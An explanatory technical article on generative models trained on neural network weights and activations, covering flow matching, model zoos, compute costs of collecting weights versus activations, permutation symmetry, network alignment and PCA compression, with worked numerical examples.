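# Generative models of trained neural network weights and activations as a source of data about network internals

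## Weights, activations and how a generative model learns them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed when the finished network runs. To produce an answer, the network combines its weights with an input and computes many intermediate numbers. An activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer for one position in the input.

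Modern networks acquire their weights through training, and nobody can yet work out everything a large network has learned by examining the raw numbers. One way to study these networks is to collect weights or activations in bulk and train a second network, called a meta-model, on them. A meta-model that can produce new weights or activations resembling the collected ones is also a generator. Its samples and its own inner workings may then serve as evidence about the networks it learned from.

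### Where weights and activations come from

Training starts from random weights. The network processes examples with known answers, and a single number, the loss, measures how far its outputs are from those answers. The training program then computes the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

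new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight. If the input is 2, the correct answer is 6 and the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so one step with a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight to 1.8, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3. Real training adjusts millions or billions of weights at once in the same way, over many batches of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training.

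For a long time, researchers viewed weights as simply the end product of training (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*). That changed as public collections of trained networks grew. *Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026), which argues that weights deserve the same standing as images or text in generative modelling, reports more than one million public checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

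Running a network, called a forward pass, produces its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the text first becomes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector, its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (an MLP), which works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives.

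The running vector that results is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers:

residual stream after layer n = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer n

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token that could come next. The residual stream has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes Gaperon, a mid-sized language model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Each layer adds to a token's vector twice, so the vector receives 64 updates between the embedding and the final scores.

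The individual numbers in that vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers, and pay less attention to individual numbers. Similarly, reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weight vector but not what the network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry.

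Activations are far more plentiful than weights. A training run yields one finished set of weights, but the trained network produces an activation for every token it processes, at every layer. When Gaperon processes a 1,000-token article, it produces 1,000 residual-stream vectors after each layer and 32,000 across all layers, whereas 1,000 finished sets of weights require 1,000 training runs. A single run can leave many checkpoints, but neighbouring ones are closely related. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) give this difference in supply as one of two reasons for modelling activations, the other being the trouble that permutation symmetry causes.

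Activations are easier to collect than weights, but they support narrower conclusions. A billion activations from one network describe only that network on the text it processed. They don't show how the network would have turned out with another random start or another training set, and studying that seems to require weights from many trained networks. The activations are also not all independent observations, because tokens from the same document share a context.

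### Learning a distribution and sampling from it

*An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), the notes for an MIT course, describes generation for any object that can be written as a vector, including weights and activations. A probability distribution records how likely each vector is, with most being unlikely, and generating an object means drawing a sample from that distribution. Nobody can write this distribution down, so the generator has to learn from a finite dataset of examples, ideally drawn independently of one another.

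The distribution of activations depends on the text. Researchers can sample it by picking a random token from a body of web pages, running the network, and recording the vector. For weights, the randomness comes from the starting values and the order of the training examples, together with any settings the experimenter chose to vary. Different web pages or settings give a different distribution, and a generator cannot correct for a lopsided one. Wang and colleagues doubt that all public checkpoints can be treated as draws from a single distribution, because the checkpoints differ in architecture, training data, optimiser and much else. It is therefore useful to have a model zoo, a set of networks that researchers train under recorded, systematically varied conditions.

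Averaging the weights of trained networks usually fails to produce a good new network. Wang and colleagues note that the loss often rises steeply along the straight line between two independently trained networks, so the midpoint of two good networks may be a bad one. A generator therefore has to learn which regions the good examples occupy. It must also do more than memorise, since a program that returned a stored training example at random would produce flawless samples but no new data.

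When weight vectors are too long for a generator to handle directly, researchers usually compress them with an autoencoder. This network has an encoder, which compresses the input to a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimises the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version. Compression works only if the data have some regularity. For example, if the second number in every pair is minus half the first, the encoder can keep only the first number. It then encodes (2, −1) as 2, and the decoder restores (2, −1) exactly. An input that breaks the pattern, such as (2, 3), also comes back as (2, −1), because the decoder can produce only pairs that fit the pattern. An autoencoder by itself does not model which codes are typical, so researchers often train a generator on the codes and pass its samples through the decoder.

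### Flow matching

Many of these generators use flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into data in many small steps. It is closely related to diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, and the paper treats the paths that diffusion models follow from noise to data as special cases.

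Write z_0 for a real example, say an activation, and draw a noise vector of the same length from a standard normal distribution. A number t between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t · noise

The mixture z_t is pure data at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. As t increases, z_t moves in a straight line at a constant velocity, noise − z_0. The generator receives z_t and t, but not the example or the noise that went into the mixture, and predicts that velocity. The loss is the mean squared error of the prediction, averaged over random choices of example, noise and t.

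Two numbers are enough to see it work. Let z_0 = (2, −1), noise = (0, 1) and t = 0.25. Then

z_t = 0.75 × (2, −1) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (1.5, −0.5)

and the target velocity is (0, 1) − (2, −1) = (−2, 2). To go from t to an earlier time t′, one adds (t′ − t) times the velocity. With the exact velocity, a single step from t = 0.25 to t′ = 0 gives

(1.5, −0.5) − 0.25 × (−2, 2) = (2, −1)

which is z_0 again. If the generator had predicted (−1.6, 1.8), the mean squared error would be 0.1 and the same step would land at (1.9, −0.95), close but not exact.

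To produce a new sample, the generator starts from pure noise at t = 1 and works down to t = 0 in many steps, predicting a new velocity at each one. A single long step would be inaccurate because the same mixture of data and noise can arise in more than one way. Suppose the dataset contains (2, −1) and (2, 1) equally often. At t = 0.5, the first example with noise (0, 1) gives the mixture (1, 0), and so does the second with noise (0, −1). The target velocities are (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) respectively, and both are equally probable. The prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, (−2, 0). A single step from (1, 0) to t = 0 therefore ends at (2, 0), halfway between the two real examples.

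Holderrieth and Erives prove that, in general, the best possible prediction averages the velocities toward all the data points, weighting each by how probable it is that the mixture came from that point. They also show that following these averaged velocities continuously still leads from the noise distribution to the data distribution. Small steps let the weighting change along the way. In the example, a point slightly above the midline, such as (1, 0.1), is a little more likely to have come from (2, 1). That probability grows as t falls, and the path ends at (2, 1).

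The direction of t is a convention that varies between papers. The formulas above follow Luo and colleagues, with data at t = 0 and noise at t = 1. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) puts noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1, and notes that diffusion papers run time the opposite way. Generators of activations differ too. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose generator takes a written description such as "Be helpful" and models the activations that go with it, also puts noise at t = 0. Replacing t with 1 − t and reversing the sign of the velocity converts one convention to the other. The worked example then becomes t = 0.75 with a target of (2, −2).

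### Four tools for reading and changing a network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its code is usually longer than the activation, unlike the short code of an ordinary autoencoder, but almost every entry is zero for any given input. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each will correspond to one recognisable concept.

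A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations, such as whether a sentence is about baseball. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. One popular way to find the direction is to average the activations separately on two contrasting sets of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and subtract one average from the other. A multiplier controls how much of the direction is added.

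A LoRA adapter is a small change to a network's weights that fine-tunes the network for a new task while the original weights stay frozen. The change to each weight matrix is low-rank, meaning it is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-8 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. Their small size makes adapters convenient training data for a weight generator, and Wang and colleagues counted over 22,000 for the LLaMA family of language models alone as of 2025.

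### What the data are wanted for

The oldest use of weights as data is to predict properties of a network. Han and colleagues trace the study of weights as data to work from 2020 and 2021 that operated directly on the parameters of many networks, for purposes such as estimating how well a network performs or finding a suitable one in a large collection. Simple statistics of the weights helped predict performance. These methods need many networks with known properties to learn from, and training those networks takes a lot of computation.

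Tools for interpreting networks also need data. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and Spiesberger (2026) trained language models to take a direction in another model's residual stream and write text that strongly activates it. The reward is the similarity between the direction and the activations the text produces, so the method needs a large and varied supply of directions but no human labels. A version built on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 wrote text that activated 89% of the SAE features held out from its training. Anyone can check an answer by running the text through the model under study, which is an advantage over tools that describe an activation in words.

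Strong steering can move an activation out of the region that the network reaches on ordinary inputs, and the text that follows tends to degenerate. Activations inside that region are called on-manifold. Luo and colleagues built the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a flow-matching model of language-model activations, partly to return edited activations to this region. Earlier work on meta-models mostly aimed to produce samples, such as new sets of weights. Luo and colleagues instead value the trained generator itself, which they use to correct edited activations and to extract features of the model under study.

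## What it costs to collect trained networks, and what it costs to collect activations

Each finished set of weights takes its own training run, so collecting them takes roughly the compute needed to train one network times the number of networks. Researchers have mostly kept this down by training very small networks. They have also saved many checkpoints from each run and, more recently, let networks share most of their training.

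### Collections of small networks

In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) published 27 zoos of image classifiers, with 50,360 networks in all. Most are convolutional networks (CNNs, a common design for images) with between 2,464 and 10,853 parameters. Three of the zoos hold ResNet-18s, a standard image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The whole collection took about 30,000 CPU hours, an average of about 36 minutes per network. The time per network must vary widely, since a ResNet-18 has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest CNN.

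In some of these zoos, only the random seed varies, across 1,000 runs. In others, the researchers also varied settings such as the learning rate, the optimiser and the method of drawing the starting weights, and repeated each combination with ten seeds. Some combinations train badly, so part of the computation goes into poor networks. For the classifiers of handwritten digits, accuracy averages 91.1% (standard deviation 0.9 points) when only the seed varies, and about 80% (standard deviation about 31 points) when the settings vary too. The researchers include poor networks deliberately, because a meta-model needs examples of both good and bad weights to learn what separates them.

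*Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues, 2022) introduced G.pt, a generator that takes a network's current weights and proposes better ones. Its training data came from more than 100,000 training runs. About 10,000 runs produced digit classifiers with only 10 hidden units, 55,000 produced small CNNs for colour photographs, and 50,000 produced controllers for Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The researchers saved 200 checkpoints from each run, 23 million in all.

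In another kind of collection, each network stores a single object. An implicit neural field is a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs, for example, whether the point lies inside a particular chair. In *HyperDiffusion*, Erkoç, Ma and colleagues (2023) fitted one such network, with about 36,000 parameters, to each 3D shape in their training data, so that a diffusion model could generate new shapes in the form of weights. The data included 3,533 cars, 6,778 chairs, 4,045 airplanes and 1,772 animations of animals. Each shape took about six minutes to fit. Fitting all the chairs one after another would take 28 days, compared with about four days to train the diffusion model on a single graphics processor, although it is easy to fit many of these networks in parallel.

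Collections of this kind can grow very large when there are many objects to fit. Han and colleagues list one, Implicit-Zoo, with over 1.4 million four-layer networks fitted to images. But each network reproduces only one object, so the collection offers little evidence about how a network learns a general task such as classification.

More recent collections of classifiers are no larger. *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025) contains 10,000 small image classifiers, and its description says that training so many networks, even small ones, is computationally intensive. *WeightCLIP* (2026) uses 10,000 small CNNs and 1,000 ResNet-18s. But the networks themselves have grown. For *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis trained four new zoos with networks of up to 86 million parameters.

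### Many checkpoints from one run

Saving another checkpoint during a training run takes only disk space, which is how collections with 50,000 or 100,000 runs reach millions of entries. Schürholt and colleagues saved the weights before training and after every epoch (one pass through the training data), which gave 51 checkpoints for most networks and about 2.6 million across the collection. Their published total of 3.8 million also includes checkpoints from a later stage, when they removed weights from the trained networks step by step.

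The 23 million checkpoints in the G.pt data are far from independent. Within a run, neighbouring checkpoints are only a few small gradient steps apart, and even distant ones share a random start, a training set and all the settings. For studying how networks differ, the data amount to roughly 115,000 observations.

The duplication can also spoil an evaluation. If a meta-model trains on epoch 40 of a run and its test set contains epoch 41, it can score well by recognising the run. Schürholt and colleagues therefore kept all checkpoints from a run in the same training, validation or test split. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026), which draws on nine zoos, follows the same rule.

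Intermediate checkpoints record how the weights moved during training, information that finished networks lack. G.pt is trained on pairs of checkpoints, an earlier and a later one from the same run, so 200 checkpoints are much more useful for training it than one.

Peebles and colleagues used permutation symmetry to enlarge their dataset, adding copies of networks with the hidden units reordered. A layer of 10 hidden units has more than 3.6 million possible orders, and producing a reordered copy takes almost no computation. The copies may help a generator treat different orders as equivalent, but they add no new behaviour to the dataset.

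### One trunk and 100 branches

The problem is much worse for language models. A common training budget is 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, doubling the number of parameters also doubles the text, so training takes four times the computation.

Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, trained 300 language models on this budget, 100 at each of three sizes: 51 million, 124 million and 355 million parameters. All use the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. At each size, 80 networks each train on their own mixture of web pages, Python code, mathematics, books and French. The other 20 train on a single kind of text, with four networks for each kind that differ only in their random seed. Comparing those four shows how much networks vary when the training mixture is the same.

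To afford this, the researchers trained a single network at each size, the trunk, for the first 85% of the steps. They then made 100 copies and trained each one on its own mixture for the remaining 15%. Every copy inherits the state of the optimiser, and the learning-rate schedule runs across both phases, so a branch simply continues the run. At the largest size, a full run has 54,142 steps of 131,072 tokens each. The trunk takes 46,021 of these steps and each branch takes 8,121, or about 1.06 billion tokens. The cost of 100 networks is then

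0.85 + 100 × 0.15 = 15.85 full runs

instead of 100. Adding more branches would bring the average cost per network closer to 0.15 of a run, but never below it.

Shorter branches would need even less training, but the networks would be more alike. With extremely short branches, all 100 would be nearly the same network, and the mixture would not have had time to affect the weights. Biggs and colleagues compared three branch lengths at the smallest size, with 12 networks for each. The table lists their measurements and the amount of training that 100 networks would need by the formula above.

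| Share of training in the branch | Cost of 100 networks, in full runs | Displacement from the trunk | Distance between mixtures relative to distance within one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15.85 | 16.5% | 4.08 |
| 30% | 30.70 | 28.7% | 3.98 |
| 60% | 60.40 | 55.9% | 2.88 |

Longer branches end up further from the trunk, but the mixtures don't separate more clearly, because networks with the same mixture also drift apart. The researchers then trained a full set of 100 small networks at 15% and another at 30%. Both sets passed their test, since networks trained on one kind of text did well on new text of that kind, and scores varied more between kinds than within them. They chose 15% because it took less compute.

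At each size, all 100 networks in the zoo share the same random start and the same first 85% of training. Differences between them can therefore show how the last part of the training text shapes the weights, but not how a different random start would change them. As a result, the zoo probably understates how much separately trained networks vary. The three sizes aren't independent repetitions either, because the researchers drew one list of mixtures and used it for all three. The shared design does keep the hidden units of the branches in matching positions, so the researchers don't have to align them as they would with separately trained networks.

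Other collections also train many networks from shared starting weights. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) describes 250 image models, 10 pre-trained and 240 fine-tuned from those 10. Erkoç and colleagues started every later fit from the weights of their first finished network, though they did so to make the weights easier for the diffusion model to learn.

### The price of a billion activations

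Two rules of thumb give a rough comparison of the compute needed to collect weights and activations. Running a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token in a forward pass. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations in total. Luo and colleagues use the training rule to estimate the compute needed for their own generator. Both rules ignore part of the computation in attention, but that part is modest for texts of the length used here.

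A full run of the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 processes about 7.1 billion tokens, so it takes

6 × 355 million × 7.1 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The zoo at that size takes 15.85 times as many operations, about 2.4 × 10²⁰ in total, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for each of the 100 networks.

Luo and colleagues collected a billion activations by running Llama1B, a language model with about 1.2 billion parameters, on a billion tokens of web text. This takes at most about

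2 × 1.2 billion × 1 billion = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The true figure could be closer to half that, because the activations come from the middle layer and the computation can stop there. So training one network in the GPT-2 zoo takes about as much compute as collecting a billion activations, even with the shared trunk. Training a separate network of the same size would take about six times as much.

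The gap widens if both kinds of data come from models of the same size. At 20 tokens per parameter, one full training run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, 72 times the compute needed to collect the billion activations. With a trunk and 100 branches, each network would still take about 11 times as much compute as the activations. Many developers train for much longer. Biggs and colleagues give the example of SmolLM, whose 135-million-parameter version was trained on more than 50 times as many tokens per parameter.

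However, counting vectors exaggerates the difference, because a set of weights is a much longer vector than an activation. Each Llama1B activation has 2,048 numbers, and each set of GPT-2 weights has 355 million. The billion activations therefore contain about 5,800 times as many numbers as one network's weights, which is a large advantage but far smaller than the billion-to-one ratio of vectors.

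Storing a billion activation vectors at two bytes per number would take about 4 terabytes. Luo and colleagues avoided storing them all by using a fixed-size buffer. One process runs the language model and writes activations to the buffer, while another trains the generator on them and clears the buffer for the next batch. But anyone who wants the same activations later has to rerun the language model.

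The estimate for activations also leaves out the training of Llama1B, which its developer had already done. That is reasonable for a study of Llama1B, but a study of how training text shapes a network's internals needs many networks, which must be trained first. Collecting their activations afterwards takes relatively little compute. Collecting a billion from each of the 100 largest GPT-2 models would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per network, adding 30% to the compute needed for the zoo.

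### Public checkpoints

Downloading networks that other people have trained avoids the computation needed to train them. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that Hugging Face hosts over 1.5 million models, with more than 100,000 added each month. Many are much larger than anything in a research zoo. By the rule above, training one 7-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations, some 25 times as many as training the whole 355-million-parameter GPT-2 zoo. Horwitz and colleagues found a family of 17,500 models related to Mistral-7B, a language model of that size. In such a family, one large training run supplies the common starting point, and many users supply the computation for their own changes to it.

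Models on Hugging Face often lack a record of how they were made. Horwitz and colleagues report that over 60% have no model card, the page where the uploader is supposed to describe the model. Fewer than 30% name the model they derive from, fewer than 15% report an accuracy, and 8% give licence details. Uploaders write this information themselves, so its quality varies. Of the 17,500 models in the Mistral-7B family, only 300 had a recorded score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model gives truthful answers.

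Missing training records are a bigger problem for explaining weights than for generating imitations of them. Suppose the downloaded weights fall into two clusters. If nobody recorded the training data, the optimiser settings or the parent model, a difference in any of these could be the cause. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* cites scarce documentation and unstandardised training as reasons to build a new collection, and Biggs and colleagues give similar reasons for theirs.

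The headline counts also include many near-copies. Horwitz and colleagues found that quantised versions, which store a model's weights at lower precision, make up a large share of the language models they mapped. Merged models, which combine the weights of existing ones, are also common. Like the checkpoints of a single run, these are not separate training outcomes. People also tend to upload models that worked, so failures are probably rarer among uploaded models than in a zoo built by deliberately varying the training settings.

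Some of the missing information can be estimated. Horwitz and colleagues predicted the accuracy of undocumented models by averaging the scores of their nearest relatives in the family tree, and the predictions were surprisingly good. But this method requires the family tree, and most models are published without a record of their parent.

A few public collections are both free and well documented, because their developers released them for research on training. Biggs and colleagues point to MultiBERTs, which varies the random seed, and Pythia, which varies model size. PolyPythias adds repeated runs to Pythia, bringing the total to fifty runs. But these suites largely keep the training text fixed, so they don't provide the variation in text that the GPT-2 zoo was built to study.

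## Preparing weights: reordered units, alignment and compression

Collected weights usually need preparation before a generator can learn from them, because networks have permutation symmetry and their weight vectors are long.

### Different weights, same function

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 3 · relu(x) + 1 · relu(−x)

The activation function relu returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The hidden units have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 1, so the weight vector is (1, −1, 3, 1). The output is 6 at x = 2 and 2 at x = −2.

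Swapping the two units gives the vector (−1, 1, 1, 3). The network still computes the same function, 1 · relu(−x) + 3 · relu(x). But the average of the original and swapped vectors is (0, 0, 2, 2). Both incoming weights are zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the counts for different layers multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a total of about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 units. Only the random seed determines which ordering a training run ends up with.

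Networks also have scaling and sign symmetries. Doubling a relu unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, since 3 · relu(x) = 1.5 · relu(2x). Any positive factor works, so the scaling symmetry gives infinitely many equivalent weight vectors. The sign symmetry applies to tanh units. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), flipping the sign of all weights into and out of such a unit also leaves the output unchanged.

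These symmetries make the distribution of weights harder to learn. A flow-matching generator first moves towards an average of many training examples, so it has to settle on one ordering of the units as the noise falls. Wang and colleagues argue that generators that ignore symmetry waste capacity on these redundant differences.

### Training on reordered copies

The simplest response is to add copies of each network with its units randomly reordered to the training data, as Peebles and colleagues did for G.pt. This works with any generator, but the generator must then model a more varied distribution and may not learn that the copies are equivalent.

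Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, added one, three or seven reordered copies of each network to the training data of HyperDiffusion, which generates 3D shapes in the form of weights. They also doubled the number of training epochs. HyperDiffusion stopped producing meaningful shapes with one added copy per network, and its training did not converge with three or more. This may be an unusually hard case, because the original networks had all started from the same trained network. That probably kept their units in matching positions, an advantage that the reordered copies removed.

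Zeng and colleagues also examined Hyper-Representations, a method whose autoencoder compresses the weights of small image classifiers. Its training uses reordered copies of the networks and an extra loss term meant to give copies of the same network similar codes. The researchers reordered the units of trained networks, passed the original and reordered weights through the autoencoder, and compared the two rebuilt networks by their difference in accuracy and their error similarity. Error similarity is the number of test images that both networks get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If the autoencoder ignored order, the accuracy difference would be 0 and the error similarity would be 1.

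Reordering alone made the rebuilt networks differ by 6.01 percentage points in accuracy, with an error similarity of 0.62. That gap is nearly half the size of the one between the original networks, which differed from each other by 12.72 points on average. Flipping signs gave a difference of 5.82 points and a similarity of only 0.19. The similarity may be lower because the method's training covers reordering but not sign flips.

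A generator can still work well despite reordered copies. In the same study, G.pt produced digit classifiers that averaged 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the networks it trained on. But these classifiers have only 10 hidden units, and G.pt starts from an existing network, which may give it an ordering to follow.

### Aligning every network to a reference

Another option is to choose one network as the reference and reorder the units of all the others to match it. Git Re-Basin is a widely used way to do this. To align network B with network A, its weight-matching version works as follows:

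1. Pick one of B's hidden layers at random and hold the order of the other layers fixed.
2. Score every pair of units, one from A and one from B, by multiplying their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and adding up the products.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's units accordingly.
4. Repeat with the other hidden layers, and keep going through all of them until nothing changes.

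Suppose A is the network above, with weights (1, −1, 3, 1), and B has weights (−0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 2.8). Pairing the units in their current order scores 2.7 + 1.7 = 4.4. Pairing A's first unit with B's second, and A's second with B's first, scores 9.5 + 2.1 = 11.6. The algorithm therefore swaps B's units, which gives (1.1, −0.9, 2.8, 1.2). The average of A and the reordered B is (1.05, −0.95, 2.9, 1.1), which computes almost the same function as either network.

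Step 3 can be solved quickly and exactly, but reordering one layer changes the scores in neighbouring layers, so the algorithm has to repeat. Finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, so the algorithm may end with an ordering that isn't the best. It needs no training data and usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

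Ainsworth and colleagues tested alignment by measuring the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the average of two networks' losses along the straight line between their weights. After alignment, the barrier disappeared for digit classifiers and for wide ResNets trained on small colour photographs. It fell by 67% for networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. Narrow networks still had a barrier, either because the algorithm missed a good ordering or because other symmetries matter. This is a problem for weight generation, since many model zoos consist of small, narrow networks.

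An extension of Git Re-Basin aligns each of several networks to the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean may itself be a bad network, and proposes merging networks in pairs instead. Aligning all the networks to a single trained reference network also avoids the problem, although two networks that each match the reference well may still match each other less well.

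### Making alignment unnecessary

A meta-model can also ignore the order of units by design. For example, it could apply the same function g to each unit's incoming and outgoing weights and add the results. For the network above, this gives g(1, 3) + g(−1, 1). Swapping the units only swaps the two terms, so the sum stays the same. This invariance suits a meta-model that predicts a network's accuracy. A generator outputs one number per weight, so it needs equivariance, meaning that when units in its input change places, the corresponding outputs do too.

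Some designs treat each layer as an unordered set of units, while others represent the whole network as a graph. These designs handle the reordering symmetry exactly, without reordered copies or alignment errors. Zeng and colleagues suggest that they may help future generators, because reordered copies worked poorly. But Wang and colleagues caution that set-based designs may miss relationships between distant layers, and that memory limits how far graph-based designs can scale.

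Training every network from a shared starting point, such as the trunk of the GPT-2 zoo, avoids the problem of reordered units when the dataset is made. To check this, Biggs and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between the weights of two models, for 40 pairs at each size, and it never rose above a linear interpolation of the two endpoints' losses. The models still differ in meaningful ways. At the largest size, the midpoint between two models trained on different kinds of text had a lower loss than both of them in only 5 of 20 pairs. Collections of networks trained from different random initializations still need one of the other approaches.

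### DeepWeightFlow

In *DeepWeightFlow*, Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026) compared generators trained with and without alignment. For each task, they trained 100 networks from separate random starts and kept only the final weights. They then trained a simple flow-matching generator on the flattened weight vectors, either directly or after aligning the networks to a single reference. They aligned transformers with TransFusion, which matches attention heads and then reorders the units within each head.

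Generated ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages measured on data. These averages have to suit the new weights, so the method still needs images from the task to recalculate them after generating the weights. Recalculation raised the generated ResNet-18s' average accuracy from 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, to about 93%.

The table gives the average accuracy of the generated networks. The wide generators have between 384 and 1,024 units in their largest layers, and the narrow ones have 64.

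| Networks | Parameters | Accuracy of training networks | Wide generator: aligned / unaligned | Narrow generator: aligned / unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers | 26,506 | 96.3% | 96.2% / 96.2% | 57.8% / 25.5% |
| Clothing classifiers | 117,770 | 89.2% | 89.1% / 89.1% | 77.8% / 53.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 272,474 | 73.6% | 75.1% / 74.9% | 20.2% / 20.1% |
| Vision transformer | 2.87 million | 83.3% | 83.0% / 82.6% | 43.1% / 12.7% |
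| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 94.5% | 93.6% / 93.5% | 29.9% / 21.9% |

Alignment greatly improved most of the narrow generators but made almost no difference to the wide ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a larger generator can compensate for unaligned data. However, each generator was trained on only 100 networks, each with its units in a single order. A wide generator could do well by learning only the weights close to those of the 100 networks, and nothing about the vast number of other orderings. So the result doesn't show that large generators learn permutation symmetry.

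Gupta and colleagues used networks ranging from a flower classifier with 131 parameters to BERT, a language model with 118 million, which they trained to predict review ratings. Aligning 100 networks took 2.4 minutes for ResNet-18 and 115 minutes for BERT. They estimate that their method might work on networks with a billion parameters, but they haven't tested this.

### Cutting weights into tokens

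A generator for BERT that worked on the raw weights would have to output 118 million numbers at once. One alternative is to cut the weights into tokens, like the pieces of text a language model processes. RPG, a diffusion-based generator described by Wang and colleagues, splits each layer into chunks of fixed length, normalises the weights layer by layer, and labels each chunk with its layer and position. SANE, another generator, also converts the chunks into learned codes.

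Splitting weights into tokens lets one generator process networks of different sizes. Weights have no natural equivalent of neighbouring words or pixels, so the choice of where to split them is somewhat arbitrary. Each token's label records where it belongs in the network, but the order of hidden units, and therefore which unit's weights the token contains, still depends on the random seed.

### Describing 100 networks with 99 numbers each

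Gupta and colleagues instead compressed their larger networks with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each network's weight vector becomes a short code that records its position along those directions. The number of directions can't exceed the number of networks minus one, just as two points lie on a line and three lie on a plane, however many coordinates each point has. So 100 networks need at most 99 numbers each, even if each network has 118 million weights.

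The aligned networks A and B from earlier show how this works. Their mean is (1.05, −0.95, 2.9, 1.1), and A differs from it by d = (−0.05, −0.05, 0.1, −0.1). Then

A = mean + 1 · d and B = mean − 1 · d

so one number, 1 or −1, is enough to recover all four weights exactly.

Standard PCA can require a table with one row and one column per weight, which would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ entries for BERT. Gram-PCA avoids this with a much smaller table that has one row and one column per network. If w_i is the weight vector of network i and μ is the mean of all N networks, the entries are

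G_ij = (w_i − μ) · (w_j − μ)

For 100 networks, the table has only 10,000 entries. These are enough for PCA because every direction it finds is a weighted sum of the differences w_i − μ, and the eigenvectors of G provide the N coefficients in each sum. The table also gives the squared distance between networks i and j, which is G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij.

PCA made the generator much faster to train without reducing the accuracy of the networks it generated. For ResNet-20, training time fell from 11.25 minutes to 1.23, and average accuracy, with alignment, went from 75.1% to 76.0%. Biggs and colleagues compressed their language models further, from 99 numbers each to 50, because a small generator learned the shorter codes much faster. Dropping the other 49 numbers changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, by about 2%.

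These codes are short only because the decoder contains so much information. It rebuilds each network as the mean plus a weighted sum of the collected networks' differences from the mean, so all 100 sets of weights must be kept. It also can't produce anything outside their span. If A and B are the only collected networks, every decoded vector has the form mean + c · d. The swapped version of A, (−1, 1, 1, 3), computes the same function as A, but no code can represent it because the first weight requires c = 41 and the second requires c = −39.

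Compression can complicate tests on held-out networks. Biggs and colleagues had to fit the compression on all 100 models, including those held out from the generator's training, because it represented models left out of the fit much less accurately. The generator never trained on the held-out models' codes, but the decoder had already been fitted using their weights.

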